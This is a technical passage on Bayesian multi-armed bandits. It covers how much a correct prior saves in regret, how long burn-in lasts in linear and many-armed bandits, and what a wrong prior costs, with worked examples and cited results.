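$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\log^2 T} \;\ge\; \frac12\sum_{a=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[h_a\!\left(\theta_a^*\right)\right].$$

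Here $h_a$ is the prior density of arm $a$'s parameter, and $\theta_a^*$ is the largest parameter among the other arms. The expectation measures how likely arm $a$ is to be almost tied with its best competitor. For two arms with normal priors whose means are $m$ apart and whose standard deviations are both $\sigma_0$, it is proportional to $e^{-m^2/(4\sigma_0^2)}/\sigma_0$, so it is small when the prior clearly separates the arms.

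This coefficient describes the problems, and a learner doesn't need to know it. Lai also gave an upper-confidence rule that attains the same leading term without using the prior. For an arm chosen $N$ times so far, the rule computes the highest mean $q$ for which $N$ times the relative entropy between the arm's average reward and $q$ is at most $\log(T/N)$. It then chooses the arm with the largest $q$. The learner only needs to know the horizon, the type of reward distribution and a range that contains the means in advance.

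If the best informed rule and Lai's rule both have regret of about $c\log^2T$ with the same $c$, the ratio of their regrets approaches one, so the relative saving from the prior goes to zero. Lai's theorem is compatible with the total saving, which is the difference between the two regrets, either leveling off or continuing to grow at a slower rate, such as $\log T$.

Kaufmann simulated bandits with 5, 10, 15 and 20 Bernoulli arms and uniform priors, for up to 20,000 decisions and 50,000 runs each. Under every rule, regret grew almost linearly in $\log^2T$. For these priors the theoretical coefficient of $\log^2T$ is proportional to $(K-1)/(K+1)$, which rises by only about a third between 5 and 20 arms. The part of regret that did not grow with $\log^2T$ increased much more with the number of arms. Regret grew faster under BayesUCB, which uses a prior, than under two upper-confidence rules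 that do not, because those two rules explore less once an arm has been tried many times. At these horizons, how a rule explored affected the slope more than whether it used a prior.

In Kaufmann's analysis, BayesUCB stays close to a prior-free rule that keeps testing an arm until the evidence against it exceeds a threshold of about $\log t$. The prior only multiplies $t$ by a constant inside that logarithm, which adds a fixed amount to the threshold. That amount becomes negligible relative to $\log t$ but does not disappear, much as a prior's effect on total log loss converges to a constant.

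### The prior as free pulls

Atsidakou and colleagues put a number on this fixed amount for normal arms. In BayesUCB, an arm's width $C$ after $N$ observations is $\sqrt{2s^2\log(1/\delta)}$, where $1/s^2 = 1/\sigma_0^2 + N/\sigma^2$. Suppose that every arm's true mean lies within its width of the estimate, which fails only rarely when $\delta$ is small. The number of times BayesUCB can choose an inferior arm then follows in a few steps:

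1. The best arm's upper limit is at least its true mean.
2. If BayesUCB chooses arm $a$, that arm's upper limit is at least as high as the best arm's.
3. The upper limit of arm $a$ is at most $2C$ above its true mean, so its gap $\Delta$ is at most $2C$.
4. Substituting the formula for $C$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \le \frac{8\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}.$$

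Only the first term remains when $\sigma_0$ is infinite, so it also applies to UCB1. The second term is the prior strength $n_0$ for normal observations. BayesUCB behaves as if it had already pulled each arm $n_0$ times without incurring regret.

With noise of 1, a prior width of 0.5, a gap of 0.5 and $\delta = 1/T$, the first term at 1,000 decisions is about 221 and the second is 4, so the prior reduces the limit from 221 pulls to 217. Each pull of this arm adds 0.5 to regret, so the prior saves 2 units out of about 110. At a million decisions, the first term is 442 and the second is still 4. In this bound, the total saving on an arm is constant and the relative saving falls as $1/\log T$.

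The 4 free pulls are a larger share of the exploration that is necessary, about 7% at 1,000 decisions. The factor of 8 comes from cautious steps in the proof, while Lai and Robbins's formula has a factor of 2, which gives about 55 pulls. The share is also larger for arms with large gaps. If the gap exceeds $\sigma_0\sqrt{8\log T}$, about 3.7 in this example, the limit falls below zero, and BayesUCB never tries the arm as long as the true means stay within their widths.

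For Bernoulli arms with a Beta($\alpha,\beta$) prior, Atsidakou and colleagues derive an upper limit of $2\log(1/\delta)/\Delta^2 - (\alpha+\beta+1)$ pulls for each suboptimal arm. A Beta(8,2) prior lowers this limit by 11 pulls, and a uniform prior lowers it by 3.

The count of free pulls depends only on the width of the prior. It does not increase when the prior correctly gives an inferior arm a lower mean, even though only a difference in means could help at a horizon of one decision. The entropy bound reflects which arm is likely to be best but ignores how precisely the learner knows each arm, so neither formula measures the full value of a prior.

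To turn the limit on pulls into a limit on Bayesian regret, Atsidakou and colleagues multiply it by the gap, sum over the inferior arms and average over the prior. They add a smaller term for the cases in which a true mean falls outside its width. In a second version of the bound, which matches Lai's rate, the part they subtract for the prior shrinks as $1/\log T$, and they conclude that the benefit of knowing the prior vanishes asymptotically. That is right for the relative saving. For the total, the shrinkage is a product of the proof, which subtracts the free pulls only for arms with gaps below $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. At 1,000 decisions this cutoff is 0.38, so the proof would ignore the 4 free pulls in the example above. In the first version of the bound they remain at every horizon. (In linear bandits with normal priors, *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026)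 similarly separates a burn-in regret that depends strongly on the prior from a long-run term that hardly does.)

The main simulation by Atsidakou and colleagues, in which BayesUCB beat UCB1, had ten arms. The first arm had a prior mean of 1 and the others 0, with a prior width of 1. BayesUCB's regret fell further when they narrowed the prior or raised the first arm's prior mean. The logarithmic bounds were much closer to the simulated regret than an older bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, which did not change with the distance between the prior means.

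Their further comparisons covered 81 combinations of settings, with 1,000 runs each. BayesUCB won all 81, even though the number of free pulls per arm ranged from one-sixteenth to 16. It also won all 81 when the noise was a coin flip between $+\sigma$ and $-\sigma$ instead of normal, so the result does not depend on the learner having the right noise distribution. All of these experiments had a horizon of 1,000. They are good evidence that a correct prior helps at that horizon, but they cannot show whether the saving grows or shrinks at longer ones.

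### Why subtracting bounds does not give the saving

The drop from 107 to 52 in the entropy bound does not prove a saving of 55, because an upper bound only limits how large regret can be. If the uninformed learner's regret is between 0 and 107 and the informed learner's is between 0 and 52, then $V(1{,}000)$ could be anything from −52 to 107. Proving that a prior saves at least a given amount requires a lower bound on regret without the prior and an upper bound on regret with it.

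The known lower bounds are too weak to show how much regret a correct prior saves. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) cites a result that, for some prior, every learner has a Bayesian regret of at least $\tfrac{1}{20}\sqrt{KT}$. For ten arms and 1,000 decisions, this bound is 5, far below the informed learner's upper bound of 52.

The two entropy bounds may not apply to the same problems. The bound of 107 is for problems in which all ten arms really are equally likely to be best. It also holds for problems with a 90% favourite only if the arms are otherwise interchangeable, so that an uninformed learner does equally well whichever arm is best.

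The entropy bound is also loose over short horizons. A learner that always chooses the 90% favourite is wrong in one problem out of ten, where it loses at most 1 per decision, so its expected regret is at most $0.1T$. At 100 decisions this bound is 10, while the entropy bound for Thompson sampling is 16.5. The simpler bound stays lower until about 272 decisions, and this early period matters most in many cold starts.

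Similar cautions apply to the free pulls, which are the difference between two upper bounds on the number of pulls. Atsidakou and colleagues point out that no finite-time logarithmic lower bounds existed for Bayesian regret.

### Fixing the prior or fixing the horizon

In a simple enough bandit, we can calculate $V(T)$ directly. Suppose two arms have normal rewards with variance 1, and the better arm has mean $m$ while the other has mean $m-\Delta$. Two learners know $m$ and $\Delta$ but not which arm is better. In 90% of problems, it is the first arm. The informed learner knows this, while the uninformed learner thinks each arm is equally likely to be better. At each decision, both learners choose the arm they think is more likely to be better.

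Neither learner needs to explore here, because a reward from either arm is equally informative about which arm has which mean. After $t$ rewards, the uninformed learner chooses the wrong arm with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{t}/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Summing $\Delta$ times this probability over all time gives a lifetime regret of about $2/\Delta$. The same calculation for the informed learner, which starts with odds of nine to one, gives about $0.84/\Delta$, so the prior saves about $1.16/\Delta$ over an unlimited horizon.

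In the table below, the gap stays at 0.2 in the second column as the horizon $T$ grows. In the last column, the gap is $2/\sqrt{T}$, so the problem is different at each horizon.

| Decisions, T | Total saving with gap fixed at 0.2 | Shrinking gap, 2/√T | Total saving with shrinking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 0.063 | 10.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 0.02 | 33.8 |
| 100,000 | 5.8 | 0.0063 | 106.9 |

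The entropy is the same in every row: 0.33 nats for the informed learner and 0.69 for the uninformed one. With a fixed gap, both learners eventually identify the better arm and the saving stops growing. If the gap instead shrinks as the horizon grows, there is never enough data to identify the better arm reliably, so the informed learner keeps its advantage to the end and the saving grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

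Reward gaps of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ cause the most regret over a horizon of $T$. Detecting a gap of $\Delta$ takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ observations, so a learner detects larger gaps well before the end, and smaller ones add little regret even if it never detects them. Liu and Li use this in their lower bounds for Thompson sampling. In one of their constructions, the gap is $1/\sqrt{8pT}$, where $p$ is the prior probability of the true world, so the problem changes with the horizon.

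The entropy bound has to hold for every prior with a given entropy, so for each horizon $T$ it must cover the hardest problem, including one whose gaps between arms are tailored to that $T$. Lai instead fixes the prior and lets $T$ grow. The lower bound in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* must also concern problems that become harder with the horizon, since regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for one fixed smooth prior would contradict Lai's result. Lai's approach is the natural one for a website whose advertisements have click rates from a stable distribution. The entropy bound is more useful as a guarantee for someone who knows the horizon but doesn't know how close the arms are.

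Under a fixed smooth prior, the hardest problems for horizon $T$ also become rare as $T$ grows. The probability of a gap below $1/\sqrt{T}$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Regret on such a problem is at most $\sqrt{T}$ over the whole horizon, so these problems add at most a constant to Bayesian regret.

The prior gives little help with the remaining small gaps, which produce most of the $\log^2T$. Take two arms with prior means of 1 and 0 and prior widths of 1, like the first arm and any other in Atsidakou and colleagues' main simulation. If the gap is 2, the first arm is better with probability 88%. That probability falls to 73% for a gap of 1 and 52% for a gap of 0.1. A smooth density has nearly the same value just above a tie as just below it, so when two arms are close, the prior gives almost even odds on which is better. The informed and uninformed learners then face nearly the same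 task, which is why their regret has the same leading term. The earlier two-arm example differed because its odds stayed at nine to one however small the gap became.

Combining these odds with the formulas from the two-arm example gives a lifetime saving of about $\Delta/2$ for small gaps. This saving goes to zero as the gap does, so the total saving, averaged over the prior, levels off at a finite value. The calculation still assumes the learner knows the size of the gap and the mean of the better arm. For learners that have to discover both, Kaufmann left open how the prior affects the smaller terms of regret.

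## How long does a cold start last?

If the total saving from a correct prior levels off, most of it comes from an early stretch of decisions. This stretch lasts a few dozen decisions in some problems and more than 100,000 in others. Whether a horizon counts as short therefore depends on how many quantities the learner doesn't know, how uncertain it is about each one relative to the noise in a reward, and how much each reward reveals.

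### Burn-in regret

In a linear bandit, each action is a vector $a$ of $d$ numbers, such as the features of an advertisement, and its mean reward is the weighted sum $\theta\cdot a$. The learner knows the features but not the weights $\theta$, so it has $d$ unknowns however many actions there are. Each reward also includes normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and no action vector is longer than $r$. The prior for $\theta$ is normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, and its total variance across the $d$ directions is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)$.

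In *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy prove that Thompson sampling with a correct prior has a Bayesian regret of at most

$$\sigma d\sqrt{T} + d\,r\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The long-run term, $\sigma d\sqrt{T}$, grows with the horizon and does not depend on the prior. The burn-in term, $d\,r\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}$, depends on the prior and does not grow. It limits the burn-in regret, the part of regret that the learner pays while it reduces its initial uncertainty to the scale of the noise. The typical length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}$, so a badly chosen action loses roughly $r\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}$, and the learner may need about one such choice for each of the $d$ directions.

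A single direction shows why the terms add. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. One observation along that direction reduces a prior standard deviation of 3 to 0.95, and a prior standard deviation of 30 to 1.00. The wider prior makes the first mistake about ten times as large, but after that the two learners are almost equally uncertain.

Most earlier bounds multiplied the two effects. One by Kalkanli and Özgür in 2020 was proportional to $d\sqrt{T(\sigma^2+r^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0))}$, as if a wide prior also increased the regret from every later decision. Russo and Van Roy had already found an additive bound in 2013, but only for rewards within a fixed range, which a normal prior on the weights does not guarantee.

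The proof by Zhu and colleagues has five steps:

1. Given the data so far, the weights that Thompson sampling draws have the same distribution as the true weights. The expected regret of a decision is therefore the expected difference between the reward that the drawn weights predict for the chosen action and its true mean reward.
2. With high probability, that difference is at most the posterior standard deviation of the action's mean reward times a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Regret is therefore at most about $\sqrt d$ times the sum of these standard deviations over all decisions.
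3. At some decisions, the posterior variance of the chosen action's mean reward is more than twice the noise variance. Each such observation removes so much uncertainty that there cannot be many of them. Their standard deviations add up to at most $3r$ times the sum of the prior's $d$ standard deviations, however long the horizon is.
4. At all other decisions, the standard deviation is comparable to the noise or smaller, and it shrinks as data accumulate. These add up to about $\sigma\sqrt{dT}$.
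5. Multiplying both sums by $\sqrt d$ gives the burn-in term and the long-run term.

A better rule could not avoid the burn-in. Each observation gives information about only one direction, so if the prior is equally wide in all directions, at least $d-t$ directions still have their full prior variance after $t$ observations. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for such priors and when every vector of length $r$ is available as an action, any rule's regret is at least proportional to the burn-in term once $T$ reaches $d$. They also prove a lower bound proportional to the long-run term for long horizons. The upper and lower bounds may not match if the prior is much wider in some directions than in others.

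### When the burn-in stops dominating

The two terms are equal at

$$T_{\text{eq}} = \frac{r^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}{\sigma^2}.$$

If $r=1$ and the prior is equally wide in every direction, this is $d/n_0$, the number of unknowns divided by the prior strength.

With 20 unknown weights, $r=1$, noise of 1 and a prior width of 3 in each direction, the total prior variance is 180, so the burn-in and long-run terms are equal at 180 decisions, at about 268 each. At 10,000 decisions, the long-run term has grown to 2,000, and the burn-in is about 12% of the total.

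The burn-in's share is $1/(1+\sqrt{T/T_{\text{eq}}})$, which falls slowly as the horizon $T$ grows, from 50% at $T_{\text{eq}}$ to 24% at $10\,T_{\text{eq}}$ and 9% at $100\,T_{\text{eq}}$. The table shows how much the share can vary at a single horizon.

| Unknown weights, d | Prior width | Decisions at which the terms are equal | Burn-in share at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 7% |
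| 200 | 0.5 | 50 | 18% |
| 20 | 3 | 180 | 30% |
| 200 | 3 | 1,800 | 57% |
| 20 | 30 | 18,000 | 81% |

So a thousand decisions is a long horizon in the first row and a short one in the last. With a prior width of 0.5, the terms become equal before the learner could have tried every direction once, so there is hardly a separate burn-in period.

These figures compare the two terms and do not predict regret. With the theorem's constants and logarithms included, the upper bound for 20 weights and a width of 3 is about 44,000 at 10,000 decisions, and the lower bound is about 1,500. The burn-in makes up 9% of the full upper bound, close to the 12% from the simple formula.

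The burn-in term also differs from the value of a prior, $V(T)$. With 20 weights, narrowing the prior from 3 to 0.5 reduces the term from 268 to 45, but it also makes the problems easier, because a bad action loses less when the true weights are smaller. The theorem assumes that the prior is correct, so it does not cover a learner that uses a wide prior when the true weights are small.

### Problems with more to learn

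Burn-in can also mean the number of decisions an algorithm needs before its regret reaches the best possible rate, as in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023). This number reflects weaknesses in the algorithm as well as the difficulty of the problem.

Some of that time is unavoidable. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives a lower bound for reinforcement learning, where actions also change the learner's state. Suppose there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and getting from one state to another can take up to about $D$ steps. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is at least $T/4$ at every horizon $T$ up to $DSA/32$. With 100 states, 10 actions and $D=50$, that limit is about 1,560 decisions. As in the linear bandit, the best possible regret combines a term that grows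 as $\sqrt T$ with a fixed burn-in term.

The burn-in can depend on more than the number of unknowns. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) studies rewards with mean $f(\theta\cdot a)$, where $f$ is a curve. Its bounds on the burn-in depend on the number of dimensions and on the shape of $f$ over its whole range. Where the curve is nearly flat, different actions give nearly the same reward, so the learner learns little from comparing them.

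### Many arms

If the arms are unrelated, each one must be learned separately. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) prove that when the arms' means come from a common prior, such as the uniform distribution, Bayesian regret is at least proportional to the smaller of $K$ and $\sqrt T$. This lower bound grows with the number of arms, $K$, only until $K$ reaches about $\sqrt T$.

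Suppose the arms' mean rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and a single trial reveals an arm's mean exactly. Trying $m$ arms loses about $m/2$ in reward, since the average arm is about 0.5 worse than the best. The best of those $m$ arms has a mean about $1/m$ below 1, so choosing it for the rest of $T$ decisions loses about $T/m$. The total loss is smallest when $m=\sqrt{2T}$, which is 100 arms for 5,000 decisions. Trying more arms than that loses more reward than it gains, even when one trial is enough to learn an arm's mean.

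By this standard, a horizon is short if it has fewer than about $K^2$ decisions, which is 400 for 20 arms and 160,000 for 400 arms. An upper-confidence rule that starts by trying every arm has regret of at least order $K$, which is more than necessary when $K$ exceeds $\sqrt T$. Bayati and colleagues show that the same rule achieves the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors, if it picks about $\sqrt T$ arms at random and ignores the rest.

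In their simulations, a greedy rule restricted to a random subset of arms did even better. Dropping a good arm after an unlucky start does little harm when there are hundreds of arms, because others nearly as good remain, but a greedy learner with only three can get stuck on an inferior one. When the researchers reduced the number of arms from 300 to 8 in another experiment, the greedy rule did much worse.

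The difficulty therefore depends on how common good arms are. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) shows that if $A$ of the $K$ arms are tied for best, the lowest regret that any rule can guarantee is about $\frac{K-A}{\sqrt{KA}}\sqrt T$. By this formula, a problem with a thousand arms, ten of them best, is exactly as hard as one with a hundred arms and a single best arm.

### What a prior saves when there are many arms

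Overman and Bayati (2026) tested priors in this setting in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, using it as a simplified model of how language models learn from automatically checked answers. They drew the success rates of Bernoulli arms from a uniform distribution. One set of simulations had 5,000 decisions and 5 to 400 arms, with 300 runs for each number of arms. The other had 50,000 decisions and 20 to 2,000 arms, with 60 runs for each number of arms.

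They compared three kinds of prior:

- The uninformative prior was uniform for every arm.
- The accurate prior had a strength of 4 and a mean equal to each arm's true success rate.
- The noisy prior also had a strength of 4, but its means included random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3.

(They kept all prior means between 0.01 and 0.99.)

Thompson sampling used each of these priors. An ordinary greedy rule used no prior. It tried every arm once and then chose the arm with the highest observed success rate. A second greedy rule skipped these initial trials and always chose the arm with the highest posterior mean. A softmax version of each greedy rule chose arms at random, with probabilities that increasingly favoured those with the highest estimates.

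With 50,000 decisions and 2,000 arms, the average regrets were:

| Rule | Uninformative prior | Noisy prior | Accurate prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 2,148 | 1,166 | 908 |
| Greedy, ignoring the prior | about 2,000 | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Greedy, using the prior | – | 177 | 156 |
| Softmax, using the prior | – | 174 | 77 |

The Thompson sampling results measure $V(T)$ directly, because the rule and the distribution of problems stayed the same while the prior changed. The accurate prior reduced regret by 1,240 (58%), and the noisy one reduced it by 982 (46%).

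With 20 arms and the same 50,000 decisions, the noisy prior did not measurably reduce regret. Thompson sampling had an average regret of 102 with the uninformative prior and 123 (margin of error about 101) with the noisy one. The quality of the prior was the same as before, but there were now 2,500 decisions per arm instead of 25, so the learner had ample data about every arm and the prior added little.

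With many arms, the greedy and softmax rules gained even more from the prior than Thompson sampling did. Thompson sampling accounts for the prior's uncertainty, which is large at a strength of 4. An arm with a prior mean of 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so among 2,000 arms many mediocre ones produce a high draw by chance, and the learner tries them. A greedy rule first tries the arms with the highest prior means, which is risky if there are few arms. With 20 arms and the noisy prior, the softmax rule that used the prior had a regret of 588, against 123 for Thompson sampling.

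At the shorter horizon, with 400 arms and the accurate prior, the greedy and softmax rules that used the prior had average regrets of 9.8 and 9.4, while every other rule had an average regret above 150. But the accurate prior is unrealistically good. The updating formula counts it as 4 observations, yet the average of 4 real rewards would typically differ from an arm's success rate by about 0.2, whereas this prior has almost no error. The noisy prior, with errors of about 0.3, is somewhat less accurate than 4 real observations, so its results are a better guide to how much a modest amount of earlier data could help.

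### An optimistic prior for every arm

A prior that is the same for every arm gives no information about which arms are good, but it can still change how a greedy learner searches. With a uniform prior, the learner can get stuck on the first arm that succeeds. Overman and Bayati therefore replaced the uniform prior with an optimistic one that has a mean of 0.9 and a strength of 1. If an arm's first pull succeeds, its estimate rises to 0.95 and the learner stays with it. If the pull fails, the estimate drops to 0.45, below that of every untried arm, and the learner tries another.

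With 5,000 decisions, the greedy and softmax rules with this prior clearly beat all the others when there were 200 or more arms. With 50,000 decisions, both rules fell behind in the middle of the range and were clearly ahead only with 2,000 arms. Overman and Bayati explain that the initial trials make up a smaller part of total regret over a longer horizon, and that a prior common to all arms does not show which ones are good.

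In the greedy version, an arm needs nine successes for every failure to stay level with the untried arms. The learner quickly drops poor arms and settles on the first one that keeps up this rate, whose true success rate is about 0.97 on average. With hundreds of arms, the best one has a success rate close to 1, so settling loses about 0.03 successes per decision, or about 150 over 5,000 decisions and 1,500 over 50,000. Trying each of 400 arms once loses about 200 successes, whatever the horizon. The optimistic prior therefore saves a fixed amount at the start but loses a little at every later decision, and on a long enough horizon the loss is larger.

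The level of optimism matters too. At 5,000 decisions, a prior mean of 0.7 was still too low to keep the learner from settling on poor arms. With a mean of 0.99, the softmax rule lost its advantage at 400 arms. One success raised an arm only from 0.99 to 0.995, so the rule could hardly distinguish successful arms from untried ones.

### Horizons shorter than the number of arms

Sometimes the learner cannot try every arm even once. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of film recommendation, where the number of films far exceeds the number of times most users will visit the site. Many standard bandit algorithms would still be trying films for the first time when the user stopped visiting.

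Choosing a random subset of arms still works here because the right subset size depends on the horizon, not on the number of arms. Bayati and colleagues note that their guarantees for the greedy rule on a subset still hold when $K$ is larger than $T$. Another option is a rule that bases when to stop looking for better arms on the common prior and the time remaining. *Information maximization for a broad variety of multi-armed bandit games* (2025) tested such a rule with 5,000 arms and 10,000 decisions, and also with as many arms as decisions. With 5,000 arms, the rule settled on a better arm than a competing algorithm did.

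Information about individual arms is more valuable than a common prior because it can show which arms are worth trying. Overman and Bayati outline an argument, but have not yet fully proved, that a softmax rule with a prior mean for each arm would have a regret of about $T\varepsilon+\sqrt T+T/K$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the prior means. This would hold even with more arms than decisions, and adding arms would not increase the regret. However, the $T\varepsilon$ term grows with every decision, so a longer horizon would require a more accurate prior.

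Knowing how arms are related shortens a cold start because the learner has fewer separate unknowns to estimate. Srivastava, Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Correlated Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse priors in which similar arms have correlated means. Suppose two arms each have a prior standard deviation of 3, their correlation is 0.95, and the observation noise has a standard deviation of 1. One observation of the first arm reduces the second arm's standard deviation from 3 to 1.3. If the arms form tight clusters, the initial phase takes about one observation per cluster instead of one per arm.

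*Speed Up the Cold-Start Learning in Two-Sided Bandits with Many Arms* (Bayati, Cao and Chen, 2022) studies arms that are pairs, such as a headline and an image for a homepage, so the mean rewards form a matrix with $d_r$ rows and $d_c$ columns. It assumes that the matrix has a low rank $\rho$, meaning that $\rho$ hidden features of each headline and each image determine all the mean rewards. This reduces the number of unknowns from $d_r d_c$ to about $\rho(d_r+d_c)$. For a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 3, the number falls from 10,000 to about 600.

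Their algorithm samples some pairs at random, estimates the whole matrix, and then runs an upper-confidence rule on the pairs that look promising. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they call a horizon long if it exceeds the number of pairs, short if it lies between $\rho(d_r+d_c)$ and the number of pairs, and ultra-short if it is below $\rho(d_r+d_c)$. On an ultra-short horizon, even the low-rank estimate is too inaccurate to be useful, so they apply the algorithm to a random block of the matrix.

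They tested it on data from NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service, with 76 groups of users and 76 groups of creators, or 5,776 pairs. At 1,000 decisions, using only a 40 by 40 block of the matrix gave half the regret of the full low-rank algorithm. At 5,000 decisions, still fewer than the number of pairs, the full algorithm was best. Its regret was 16% lower than with the block and 49% lower than that of an upper-confidence rule that ignored the matrix structure and used a random subset of pairs. The best way to handle the cold start therefore changed between 1,000 and 5,000 decisions.

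Prior information can also make a cold start longer. In simulations by Srivastava and colleagues, a learner without prior information tried each arm once, and its regret began to grow more slowly after 100 decisions. Another learner had a prior that counted as just one observation per arm and gave every arm a mean of 30. This was the correct average over all the arms, but it hid the large differences between them. The learner had to sample poor arms repeatedly to find out that they were poor, and its initial phase lasted about 4,500 decisions.

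## What does a wrong prior cost, and how can the cost be limited?

Most of the results so far assume a correct prior, but real priors are always somewhat wrong. How much the error harms performance depends on its size, on how concentrated the prior is, and on whether the learner collects the data that would correct it.

### The crossing point in estimation

Take again a learner that does not choose its observations, and suppose its prior mean misses the true value by $b$. After $n$ observations the prior mean still has weight $n_0/(n_0+n)$, so the estimate is off by $n_0b/(n_0+n)$ on average. Noise in the data adds a variance of $n\sigma^2/(n_0+n)^2$. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

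$$\frac{n_0^2b^2+n\sigma^2}{(n_0+n)^2}.$$

The sample mean has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. Comparing the two and cancelling the terms they share shows that the prior helps whenever

$$b^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{2}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The right-hand side shrinks as data accumulate, but it never falls below $2\sigma^2/n_0$. An error of up to $\sigma\sqrt{2/n_0}$ therefore never hurts, however long the learner goes on. A larger error helps only until the crossing point,

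$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{b^2-2\sigma^2/n_0}.$$

For a prior of strength 10, the results are:

| Error of the prior mean, in units of σ | When the prior helps | Largest increase in squared error | Lifetime saving, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always | none | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | always | none | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | before 20 observations | 4% | 1.5 |
| 1 | at the first observation only | 178% | −5.6 |
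| 2 | never | 925% | −34.2 |

A prior that is off by 0.5 makes every estimate after the twentieth slightly worse, but it still reduces the total error over all estimates. The prior stops reducing this total when it is off by about 0.64. Even a terrible prior adds only a finite amount of total error, because the excess error per estimate eventually falls as $1/n^2$, as does the reduction in error from a good prior.

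The effect of a wrong prior depends on its strength as well as its error. When the error is 0.5, raising the strength from 10 to 100 turns a lifetime saving of $1.5\,\sigma^2$ into a loss of $18.7\,\sigma^2$.

For a normal prior, the harmless range extends $\sqrt2$ prior standard deviations either side of the prior mean. Even when the prior is correct, the true value falls outside this range in about 16% of problems, and the prior eventually does harm in those. The same formulas apply to a click rate $\theta$, with $\sigma^2 = \theta(1-\theta)$. For example, a Beta(8,2) prior never does harm if the true rate is between about 0.58 and 0.92. If the true rate is 0.4, the estimate based on this prior beats the observed frequency only for the first two observations.

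### When the prior affects which data arrive

A wrong prior can do more damage in a bandit than in passive learning, because it may lead the learner to avoid the arm whose rewards would show that the prior is wrong. Whether this happens can depend more on how the prior ranks the arms than on the size of its error.

*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) reports an experiment with wrong prior information about two arms, whose true means are 0.6 and 0.5. The learner has 500 earlier rewards from each arm in a related problem, and a limit on how far each mean may have shifted since. In the mildly wrong case, the earlier rewards and the limit together imply that the better arm's mean is at most about 0.54, which is too low but still above the other arm's mean. Regret stays logarithmic, and is lower than without the earlier data because they help rule out the worse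 arm. In the severe case, the implied maximum is 0.45, so the worse arm looks better. The learner then chooses it almost every time, and regret grows linearly.

The severe error did much less harm when the earlier data came from a learner designed to minimise regret. That learner had seldom chosen the arm that looked bad, so the data contained little misleading evidence about it.

### Two arms and two possible worlds

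Liu and Li study the effect of a prior's confidence in a much simpler bandit, with two arms and two possible worlds. The safe arm gives a reward with probability ½ in both worlds. The other arm gives a reward with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$ in one world and $\tfrac12-\Delta$ in the other. The learner uses Thompson sampling, and its prior gives probability $p$ to the true world.

Suppose the uncertain arm is really the better one, but $p$ is small. The learner then nearly always chooses the safe arm, which reveals nothing because it pays the same in both worlds. At first, only about one decision in $1/p$ provides any information. The worst-case regret over gaps is proportional to

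$$\sqrt{T/p}.$$

If the uncertain arm is worse and the prior assigns this a probability $p$ close to 1, the learner still tries that arm occasionally because the prior leaves some probability that it is better. The worst-case regret is then proportional to $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$. Over 10,000 decisions, a prior that puts 99% probability on one world gives a regret rate of 10 if that world is the true one and 1,000 if it is not.

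Liu and Li prove upper and lower bounds with these rates. The upper bounds also assume that no single reward is vastly more likely in one world than in the other. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart, so the bounds show how regret scales but not how large it is. For $p=0.01$ and $T=10{,}000$, the lower bound is about 4, while the upper bound exceeds the total reward available. A simpler argument gives a more useful upper bound of about 2,370. Bayesian regret includes $p$ times the regret in the true world, so regret in the true world is at most the Bayesian regret divided by $p$, and the entropy bound limits the Bayesian regret.

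### How unlucky can the learner get?

The proof of the $\sqrt{T/p}$ rate relies on a property of Bayes' rule. Let $p_t$ be the posterior probability of the true world. Liu and Li show that $1/p_t$ is a martingale, so its expected next value equals its current value.

The reason is that $1/p_t$ is one plus the odds against the true world, and each reward multiplies those odds by the ratio of its probability in the false world to its probability in the true one. Averaged over the rewards that the true world produces, this ratio is one, because the true-world probabilities cancel and the false-world probabilities add up to one. This is true whichever arm the learner chooses.

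A positive quantity with a constant average can't often become very large, so the chance that $p_t$ ever falls from $p$ to a lower level $B$ is at most $B/p$. For example, a learner that starts at 1% has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever falling to 0.1%.

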